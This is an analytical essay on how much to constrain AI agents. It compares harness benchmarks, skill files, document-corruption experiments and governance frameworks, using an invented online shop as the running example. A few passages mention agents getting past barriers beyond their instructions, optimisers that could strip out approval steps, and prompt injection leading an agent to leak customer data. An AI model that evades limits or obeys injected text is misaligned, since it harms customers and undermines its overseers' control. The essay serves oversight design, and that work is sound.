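With only 60 tasks, a gap of a few points could be chance, but MiMo V2 Pro's 18-point gap between Claude Code and Hermes Agent is less likely to be chance. No harness was best for every model, since GPT-5.4 did best in Codex and the other three did best in Hermes Agent.

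The scores don't follow Hammant's distinction between harnessed and unharnessed products either. OpenClaw and Codex both average 41.7% across the four models. This is weak evidence about his categories because every run took place in an isolated container, but it gives no sign that OpenClaw's looser defaults helped or hurt performance.

Ding and colleagues attribute part of the spread to speed. Each task had a time limit of between five and 20 minutes, and runs in Claude Code more often reached the limit before producing anything that the graders could mark. The researchers also varied this restriction separately. Halving the time limit sharply reduced performance for every model tested, while doubling it brought smaller gains. Doubling it raised GPT-5.4's score from 50.3% to 56.5%, about as much as moving the model from OpenClaw to Codex.

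The gaps between harnesses show that the choice of harness can substantially change a model's performance, which supports half of Liu's claim. They are weak evidence about the effect of restriction, because the harnesses differ in many other ways, including their prompts, tools and error recovery. Liu himself says that such comparisons are not clean causal estimates. CaMeL mainly removes options, so tests of it come closer to isolating the effect of restriction. In those tests, the performance loss was small for GPT-5.5 but severe for the weakest model.

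### Instructions on file

Skill files, which an agent can open when a task calls for them, are another kind of help. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skill files that people had prepared. With the files, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. In an earlier edition of the benchmark, summarised in *SoK* (2026), the rate rose from 24.3% to 40.6%.

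The quality of the files mattered more than the quantity. Sets of at most three modules did better than larger or exhaustive ones. When the agents wrote their own files before starting, they did 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points worse than with no files in the three combinations tested. Sometimes the agents never found the files they had written, or the files presented wrong information as certain.

Some of the gain came from information in the skill files about how the benchmark marks answers. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, compared the instructions, skill files and marking programs for the tasks. One task asks for an earthquake-related distance, and the marking program accepts only answers within ten metres of the value given by one particular map projection. The skill file names the projection, but the task doesn't. Average scores on this task were 4.9%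 without the file and 77.1% with it. Zhang and Long found three tasks of this kind, and leaving them out reduced the average gain in their data from 18.7 to 16.1 points.

They also checked whether skill files lower performance on some tasks, as the raw scores suggest, and found no statistically significant loss on any task. With at most three runs per condition, though, the test could easily have missed a real loss. In WildClawBench, added skills raised GPT-5.4's overall score by 5.2 points and its coding score by 22.4, but its score on tasks that involve coordinating with other people fell by 48.5. There were only six of those tasks, so the fall may be partly noise.

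SkillsBench clearly shows that good advice helps agents, but none of this shows that restriction improves performance. A skill file is a guide in Böckeler's sense, and an agent can leave it unopened or read it and not follow it.

### What organisations choose

Organisations' choices provide indirect evidence, because a firm that bears the consequences of failures has a reason to find out what works. Kumar and colleagues cite *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, December 2025) as finding that systems in use usually follow a hand-coded workflow rather than a reason-and-act loop. Pan and colleagues also reported that 68% of production agents run for at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. Kumar and colleagues say that production teams care more than researchers do about simplicity, control and predictable costs.

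Liu likewise calls workflow systems the dominant choice for developers who want explicit control over the steps, especially where regulation, audits or business rules require a fixed sequence, but he has no survey to support this. At least one large vendor, Salesforce, has responded to the same demand. Its Agentforce platform now includes Agent Script, a language in which customers can write some steps as fixed rules and leave others to the model.

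This is consistent with Hammant's belief that augmented deployment is the most common pattern, but doesn't establish it. Pan and colleagues studied people who build agents. If fixed sequences are common even among them, they are presumably more common still in ordinary software with one model call added, which its makers may not call an agent. The study would then underestimate how common augmented deployment is.

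However, a hand-coded workflow isn't necessarily augmented in Hammant's sense, because a step inside it may be an agent with a command line, as in Cline's triage system. The answer also depends on whether one counts deployments or model use. A company might have 20 workflows that each use a model for one step, and also 500 programmers who use coding agents all day. Most of its deployments would then be augmented, but most of its model use might not be. Hammant's claim is about what organisations choose, so counting deployments is closer to what he means, but nobody seems to have done it.

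Organisations' choices do not show that workflows perform better either. A firm may accept worse results in exchange for a predictable bill, or may not have changed its system since building it in 2024. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found many controlled evaluations but much less evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation.

### Will better models need less harness?

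If vendors can train a model to do what its harness now does, today's comparisons will soon be out of date. Guo and colleagues report that vendors and researchers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. They say this doesn't eliminate the harness, but leaves open how much of an agent's behaviour belongs in the model and how much in the software around it.

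The answer depends on why a part is there. Some parts compensate for a weakness in the model, while others limit its authority. Prompts to make a plan, reminders of the goal and some memory aids are useful only while the model does badly without them. The 50-euro refund limit is there because the shop doesn't want anyone to pay out more without a second opinion, and the shop would apply the same limit to an excellent new clerk.

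Training should gradually make the compensating parts unnecessary, but the evidence so far is mixed. In the data that Zhang and Long analysed, skill files added 22.0 points in an earlier batch of runs and 17.0 points in a later batch with stronger models. The gain was smaller partly because the stronger models already passed more tasks without help and had less room to improve. The later batch also ran mostly in a different harness. In the current edition of SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness scored highest without skill files, and it still gained 15.8 points with them. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1. A model apparently has to be fairly capable to use good instructions.

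Some instructions will also stay useful because they contain local facts. A model can learn in training how to handle a return, but not that this shop accepts returns within 14 days of delivery or that it changed the rule last Tuesday. Someone has to put those facts in the prompt, or in a file or database the agent can consult.

Liu gives a different reason to expect harnesses to last. He argues that as models improve, people give them more ambitious work, which demands more of the harness. This is plausible, and it fits the shift from models that answer questions to models that run for hours. But the benchmark figures he cites include scores of around 15% for systems based on GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Those scores show that an old model fell far short of people, but they don't show how the need for a harness changes as models improve. Liu does call this an open empirical question.

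Harnesses may remain in use after people stop building them by hand. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that optimises skill files automatically. Agents passed 60.7% of SkillsBench tests with its files, 56.4% with files that people had prepared and 45.5% with none. Agents that simply wrote their own files again did worse than those with none, passing 42.9%, so the gain seems to come from the optimisation. Liu cites another project, Agentic Harness Engineering, that automatically revised an agent's harness ten times and raised the agent's score on a set of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. The harness that people had designed for Codex scored 71.9%. In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose also automating the design of the process that revises harnesses. They present algorithms but no results yet.

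Automatic revision is riskier for the parts that limit the agent's authority. An optimiser that keeps whatever raises the score may remove approvals because they slow the agent down. The shop could let such a system rewrite its agent's prompts every night, as long as the refund limit is stored where the system can't edit it.

These limits are still useful when models become more capable. A very capable model can still lack a fact, such as that a customer has already received a refund by bank transfer. It can also follow an injected instruction more competently. If a capable agent goes beyond its instructions, it can find ways through barriers that would have stopped a weaker one, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

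A good record can justify a looser limit. If the shop's agent handles a thousand refunds correctly, the owner might reasonably raise its limit from 50 euros to 100, as she would for a clerk. She would be delegating more authority, but she would still need code to enforce the new limit.

Many parts of a harness both help the agent and constrain it, which makes them easy to remove by mistake. A test suite helps a coding agent find its errors and also blocks faulty code. A sandbox gives the agent somewhere to try things out and also keeps it away from the order records. Developers asked agents to plan before starting partly to get better work from models that planned poorly. But a plan also gives a person something to reject, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. A vendor that dropped the planning step because its newest model no longer needed it would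 also remove that check.

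## How should the constraint be matched to the task?

A tightly constrained model can do more lasting harm than an agent with far more freedom. Suppose the online shop adds a summary field to its customer database. Each night, code sends a model the messages a customer wrote that day and saves the model's one-line summary in the customer's record. The model has no tools and the code fixes every step, so the deployment is augmented. A customer complains that her kettle arrived cracked, and the model summarises the complaint as "customer dropped kettle". For months, clerks who open her record treat her as careless, and none of them has a reason to look up her original message.

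The containment level limits what a model can do, but it doesn't determine how long a mistake will last. For example, when the shop's coding agent, which plans its own steps, breaks the returns page, a test fails within a minute and a programmer undoes the change with one command.

### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

Hammant covers this with an overlay that uses two measures from the running of computer systems, the mean time to detect a fault and the mean time to repair it. Each can be short or long, which gives four combinations:

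- **Fast to notice, fast to repair.** A linter or an autocomplete suggestion is visibly wrong at once, and correcting it takes seconds.
- **Fast to notice, slow to repair.** A Zapier job mangles 10,000 records overnight. The owner knows by morning, but unwinding the damage takes a week.
- **Slow to notice, slow to repair.** A model writes a plausible but wrong summary into a customer record. By the time anybody notices, people have trusted it and copied it into reports.
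- **Slow to notice, fast to repair.** Hammant's post has no example of this. A wrong closing date on a web page that few customers visit would be one.

Repair time tends to follow the horizontal axis of his chart, because programmers can revert versioned files but have no equivalent way to undo a record that people have already relied on. He argues that detection time depends on how people use the output rather than on what kind of system produced it, so it follows neither axis.

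The kettle summary supports his view. An error from that slot could last for years in a field that only clerks read, but the customer would object to it within seconds if the shop showed her each summary at the start of her next chat.

But use isn't the whole explanation, because someone who reads an error promptly may not recognise it without something to compare the output with. Reid and colleagues point out that software is unusual in that programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the output, and a long-range plan has no correct answer to check it against. A manager might read a wrong summary of a contract on the day the model writes it and still sign the contract.

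Hammant also calls the two times independent. That is reasonable for a single record, since correcting the kettle summary takes the same few minutes in March or July. It isn't true of a system that keeps running, because errors accumulate until someone notices.

### An invented example: 500 records a day

Suppose that the summary slot updates 500 customer records a day, that 2% of its updates are wrong, and that a clerk needs 15 minutes to correct each one. These numbers are invented. The slot then adds ten wrong records a day:

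| Noticed after | Wrong records | Time to correct them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 2.5 hours |
| 30 days | 300 | 75 hours |
| 120 days | 1,200 | 300 hours |

Three hundred hours is seven and a half working weeks for one clerk. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each update concerns a different record and that the clerk already knows which updates are wrong. If she doesn't, she has to check all 60,000, which at two minutes each takes 2,000 hours, or about a year's work. The table also leaves out decisions that staff have already based on the errors, such as refusing a customer a replacement because of a false record that she had dropped her kettle.

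The shop could reduce the repair time by saving the old text whenever the slot overwrites it. A program could then restore every record at once, but doing so would also discard 58,800 correct updates and anything clerks had since added by hand.

Checking a few records each day shortens the detection time. Suppose 98% of updates are correct, and a clerk picks 20 of that day's updates at random and compares each with the customer's messages. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so each day she has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding at least one error. On average she finds the first on the third day.

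| Updates checked each day | Clerk's time each day | Average wait for the first error found | 95% chance of finding one within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes | 5.5 days | 15 days |
| 20 | 40 minutes | 3 days | 8 days |
| 50 | 100 minutes | 1.6 days | 3 days |

If the clerk finds the first error on day eight, the slot will have written about 80 wrong records, and correcting them will take 20 hours instead of 300.

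Sampling has drawbacks too. At 20 updates a day, 120 days of checking takes 80 hours, even if there are no errors to find. The shop could check more heavily after a change to the model or the prompt, when new faults are most likely, and less at other times. A clerk who misses half of the errors she checks will also take nearly twice as long to find the first. She then has to check more records, because correcting that one error leaves the others in place.

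Sampling is unlikely to catch rare errors. If one update in 10,000 contains a disastrous error, such as another customer's address, a clerk who checks 20 updates a day will take 500 days on average to find one. To catch such errors, the shop needs a rule in code that checks every update.

### Errors in long document edits

The 2% is invented, but researchers have measured how often models damage documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research tested 19 models on 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, genealogy and music notation.

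The researchers avoided having to write a correct answer for each edit by pairing every instruction with one that undoes it. In the accounting example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original. The researchers chained ten such pairs, making 20 edits, and after each pair a program compared the result with the original document. They wrote a separate comparison for each field, so that changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers a recipe's score but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

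| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three strongest models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. A manager who checked only the first couple of edits would have learnt little about the final document. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits (91.5 and 91.1) but finished at 48.3 and 64.1.

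The main experiment tests fairly directly whether tight constraint prevents such damage, because each model was in effect filling a slot. The researchers fixed the sequence, and the model had no tools and returned only edited files. The documents still deteriorated. When the researchers gave four of the models tools and a basic agent harness, their final scores were about six points lower on average, so an agent's freedom didn't help in this experiment either. The paper acknowledges that a more elaborate harness might have done better.

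The rates don't apply directly to the shop. Few offices split and merge the same ledger ten times. The scores are also weighted measures of similarity, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the entries are wrong. The newest models in the test did far better than the older ones, which suggests that later models will do better still. The simulation didn't check the files between edits, whereas accounting software could at least confirm that the total hadn't changed.

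Laban and colleagues describe the errors as silent, but no human readers took part in their experiment. It shows that errors arise and accumulate when nobody checks, but not how many an accountant would have noticed, or how soon. Hammant's claim that a tightly constrained system can do slow, lasting harm therefore has good support on how the errors arise, but much less on how long they last or how much harm they do.

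Python code was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models (17 of 19) still scored at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, did so in only 11 fields, and models generally did worse on natural-language documents such as earnings statements. If Reid and colleagues are right that errors surface quickly in software, then some of the fields where models make the most errors are also those where people are slowest to notice them.

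Damage accumulated in the experiment because each edit started from the output of the one before. The shop's slot can likewise carry an old error forward indefinitely if it revises yesterday's summary every night. The experiment therefore also suggests writing each summary afresh from the customer's original messages, which gives an error in one summary a chance of disappearing from the next.

A well-designed workflow won't necessarily prevent errors from spreading. In *How a structured workflow can rein in AI’s rogue agents*, Bulycheva and Schmedders (2026) argue that businesses should design a workflow first and use models only in the steps that need them. (Bulycheva works for Intapp, a software company.) To show the danger of agents, they borrow an example from the consultancy McKinsey, in which an agent that processes credit data classifies a short-term debt as income, and the mistake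 carries through into credit scores and loan approvals. But their workflow would also use models to classify and extract data. If a model in one of those steps returned "income" in a valid format, the same mistake would reach the same loan decision. The workflow would make the mistake easier to trace and quicker to repair, but someone would still have to notice that something was wrong.

### Tiers of risk

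The Thoughtworks retreat report recommends setting autonomy separately for each system instead of using one policy for a whole organisation. It bases the level of autonomy on the system's risk, reversibility and *blast radius*, which is everything a wrong action could damage given the system's access. The levels range from people working closely alongside the software to the software running unattended.

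Hammant endorses this advice and writes that his horizontal axis and his detection-and-repair overlay measure exactly these two things, reversibility and blast radius. That is roughly right for reversibility but doubtful for blast radius, since he says in the same post that the order of his waypoints doesn't represent reach. A generated video is further right on his chart than program code, yet faulty payment code can do much more damage than a bad video. A deployer has to work out the blast radius separately, by listing what the system's credentials can change and what other software will do with the result.

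The retreat report also has a simpler green, amber and red scheme. Green covers personal use, amber covers use by a team whose members have had training, and red covers company-wide tools, which need professional engineers. The colours depend on how many people use a tool rather than how much damage it can do. In one incident in the report, an accountant built an app with Copilot and accidentally exposed customer data to the open internet. The app would have been green if only the accountant used it. The report pairs the colours with continuous scanning of agents' logs, which might have caught the exposure, but only after it had happened.

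In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) separates the factors that make a failure severe from those that make it likely. Severity depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether those changes are reversible. Likelihood depends on how freely the agent sets its own steps, how much outside material it reads, whether another company runs it, and how complex the task and the system are. IMDA notes that fixed workflows suit some tasks better than agents do. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.

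Neither of IMDA's lists, which it calls non-exhaustive, includes how long an error would go unnoticed. IMDA gives an agent that summarises internal meetings as an example of low impact. But an error in a summary could cause harm slowly, because staff may spend months carrying out a decision that nobody made at the meeting. IMDA recommends monitoring and regular audits once an agent is running, but it would be more useful to consider detection time earlier, when an organisation is still choosing how much freedom to give the agent.

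One of IMDA's case studies shows how easily an organisation can overestimate reversibility. Dayos, a business-automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step, and then made three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Resolve them without an engineer; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
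| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

Dayos treats everything in its largest tier as reversible, but reversing an action doesn't necessarily undo its consequences, which grow the longer an error goes unnoticed. Suppose the agent mistakenly gives an employee access to the salary files the day after an audit. An administrator can withdraw the access in seconds, but by the next audit the employee may have had two weeks to read the files, and that audit may not include him. He is also unlikely to report the error, since he asked for the access.

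The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. An organisation fills one in for each deployment, so the same agent may have several. The profile lists actions as permitted, conditional or prohibited. It also contains a register of consequential events, which records whether each action is reversible, what check it must pass and who approves it. An agent starts with few permissions and gets more only after meeting standards that the organisation wrote down in advance.

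Authorising a deployment instead of a product is sensible, for the same reasons that apply to Hammant's levels. But the Forum's playbook is about agents and classes fully scripted workflows as ordinary automation, so the shop's summary slot would not need a profile. A register entry for "writes to customer record" would, however, be an obvious place to note that an error might last for months.

Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give similar advice in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). For repetitive tasks, they suggest considering alternatives that may be less risky than an agent, including dropping processes of little value. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes further advice to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and prioritise reversibility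 and containment over efficiency.

Replacing an agent with a slot reduces the damage any one action can do. But it doesn't help anyone notice errors sooner, and a small error rate adds up fastest in repetitive tasks. Dropping the process solves both problems. If hardly any clerks read the nightly summaries, the shop could stop writing them.

### Which advice rests on evidence

Most of this advice comes from practitioners' experience, and none of it comes from comparing organisations that used tiers with organisations that didn't. IMDA incorporated feedback from more than 60 companies, and its case studies describe what companies say they did. The Forum drew on working groups, workshops and interviews. Thoughtworks reported on 40 informal sessions. It says the more effective organisations had tiers, but it doesn't explain how effectiveness was measured.

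Some of the recommendations can be compared with experiments all the same:

| Recommendation | Who makes it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Match autonomy to risk and reversibility | Thoughtworks, IMDA, World Economic Forum | Sound reasoning and experience, but no outcome data |
| Enforce limits in software, not only in prompts | IMDA, World Economic Forum | Controlled tests of harnesses, though with staged attacks |
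| Require human approval for irreversible actions | IMDA | Weak as a sole safeguard, since Anthropic's testers missed most planted dangerous commands |
| Audit a sample of finished work | Dayos, in IMDA's framework | Arithmetic, provided that reviewers recognise errors |
| Start with low-risk tasks | Australian Cyber Security Centre, World Economic Forum | Limits the damage by design, but no trial |

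Human approval alone is too weak a safeguard for irreversible actions. A hard limit in code should come first, with a person deciding only on the actions it allows through. Where possible, the organisation should also make these actions reversible, for instance by holding a large payment for a day before it leaves the account.

### Three tasks

A deployer can choose a level of constraint by asking what a wrong action could damage, who would notice and how soon, what it would take to undo the action and its consequences, and how many times a day the system will repeat the action.

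**Sorting e-mail.** The shop's four-label classifier is already as constrained as a model can usefully be. If it labels a refund request "delivery", the customer will probably write again within days. If it chooses "other" and nobody opens that folder, the message may sit there for weeks. Someone can then move it in seconds, but the 14-day period for returns may already have run out. Having a clerk clear the "other" folder every day would solve most of this problem, and constraining the model further would not help.

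Deleting junk mail is a separate action and needs a different rule, even if the same model identifies the junk. Code could move the messages to a holding folder for 30 days before deleting them, so that staff can recover them during that time and no clerk has to approve each deletion.

Changing code suits a harnessed agent, because a programmer often can't list the steps in advance and tests reveal many errors within minutes. Reverting a change is easy, but it doesn't undo the effects the change has already had. If a wrong date comparison has made the returns page refuse valid returns for two months, restoring the old code won't refund the customers who were turned away.

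The shop should therefore set the level according to what the code does. Its agent might edit help pages freely, need a programmer's approval for anything that handles money, and have no access to the live database. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, is similar: by default it can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Approval for a shell command can be permanent, which is riskier, although the software requires fresh approval if a later command looks suspicious. Users can relax the settings for a prototype that has no live credentials, and IMDA's account recommends stricter ones for a project with access to secrets or live systems.

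An organisation can also limit the damage an agent can do by limiting who uses it. When Singapore's government technology agency introduced coding agents in October 2025, it gave them only to its own staff, for low-risk systems, with no connections to external tool servers. It began extending them to other agencies after working on logging and further controls.

**Issuing payments.** A customer who receives a refund of 4 euros instead of 40 will complain, but one who receives 400 may not, so the shop has to check for overpayments itself. It can check every refund rather than a sample, because code can compare each one with the original order on the same day. Recovering the money is slow and sometimes impossible. Payments therefore belong in a fixed workflow as far as possible, where a model proposes each payment and code decides whether to issue it.

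Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells privacy technology, describes strict constraints on the agent that runs its own payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, limits expenses and caps the total transfer. The agent never receives salaries or bank details. A protected part of the hardware does the calculations and blocks anything the credential doesn't allow. The cap includes a margin above base salaries, so a small overpayment could still get through, and the employee who received it would have little reason to report it.

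The same reasoning applies to the separate actions of one system. The shop's refund agent might need all of these arrangements at once:

| Action | When someone would notice an error | What undoing it takes | Suitable constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer a question | At once | Asking again | The agent decides |
| Look up an order | Usually during the conversation | Nothing, if the data stays inside the shop | The agent decides, with access to that customer's orders only |
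| Write a summary in the customer's record | Perhaps after months | Correcting it and tracing who relied on it | A fixed slot with a link to the original messages, and daily sampling |
| Refund up to 50 euros | The same day, if code compares refunds with orders | Asking for the money back | The agent requests it, and code enforces the limit and a daily total |
| Refund more than 50 euros | The same day, with the same comparison | The same, with more at stake | A clerk approves it, below a higher limit in code |
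| Change the account that receives refunds | When a customer complains that no money arrived | Possibly nothing works | The agent has no access |

In Hammant's terms, this agent is harnessed for refunds and acts as a slot when it writes summaries. It has no access to account details.

The rows also affect one another. Looking up an order is harmless while the agent can reply only to the customer who placed it. If the shop later lets the agent e-mail couriers and suppliers, an injected instruction could make it send them the customer's address, and nobody can undo a disclosure. The owner would then have to reconsider the constraint on looking up orders, even though that action had not changed.
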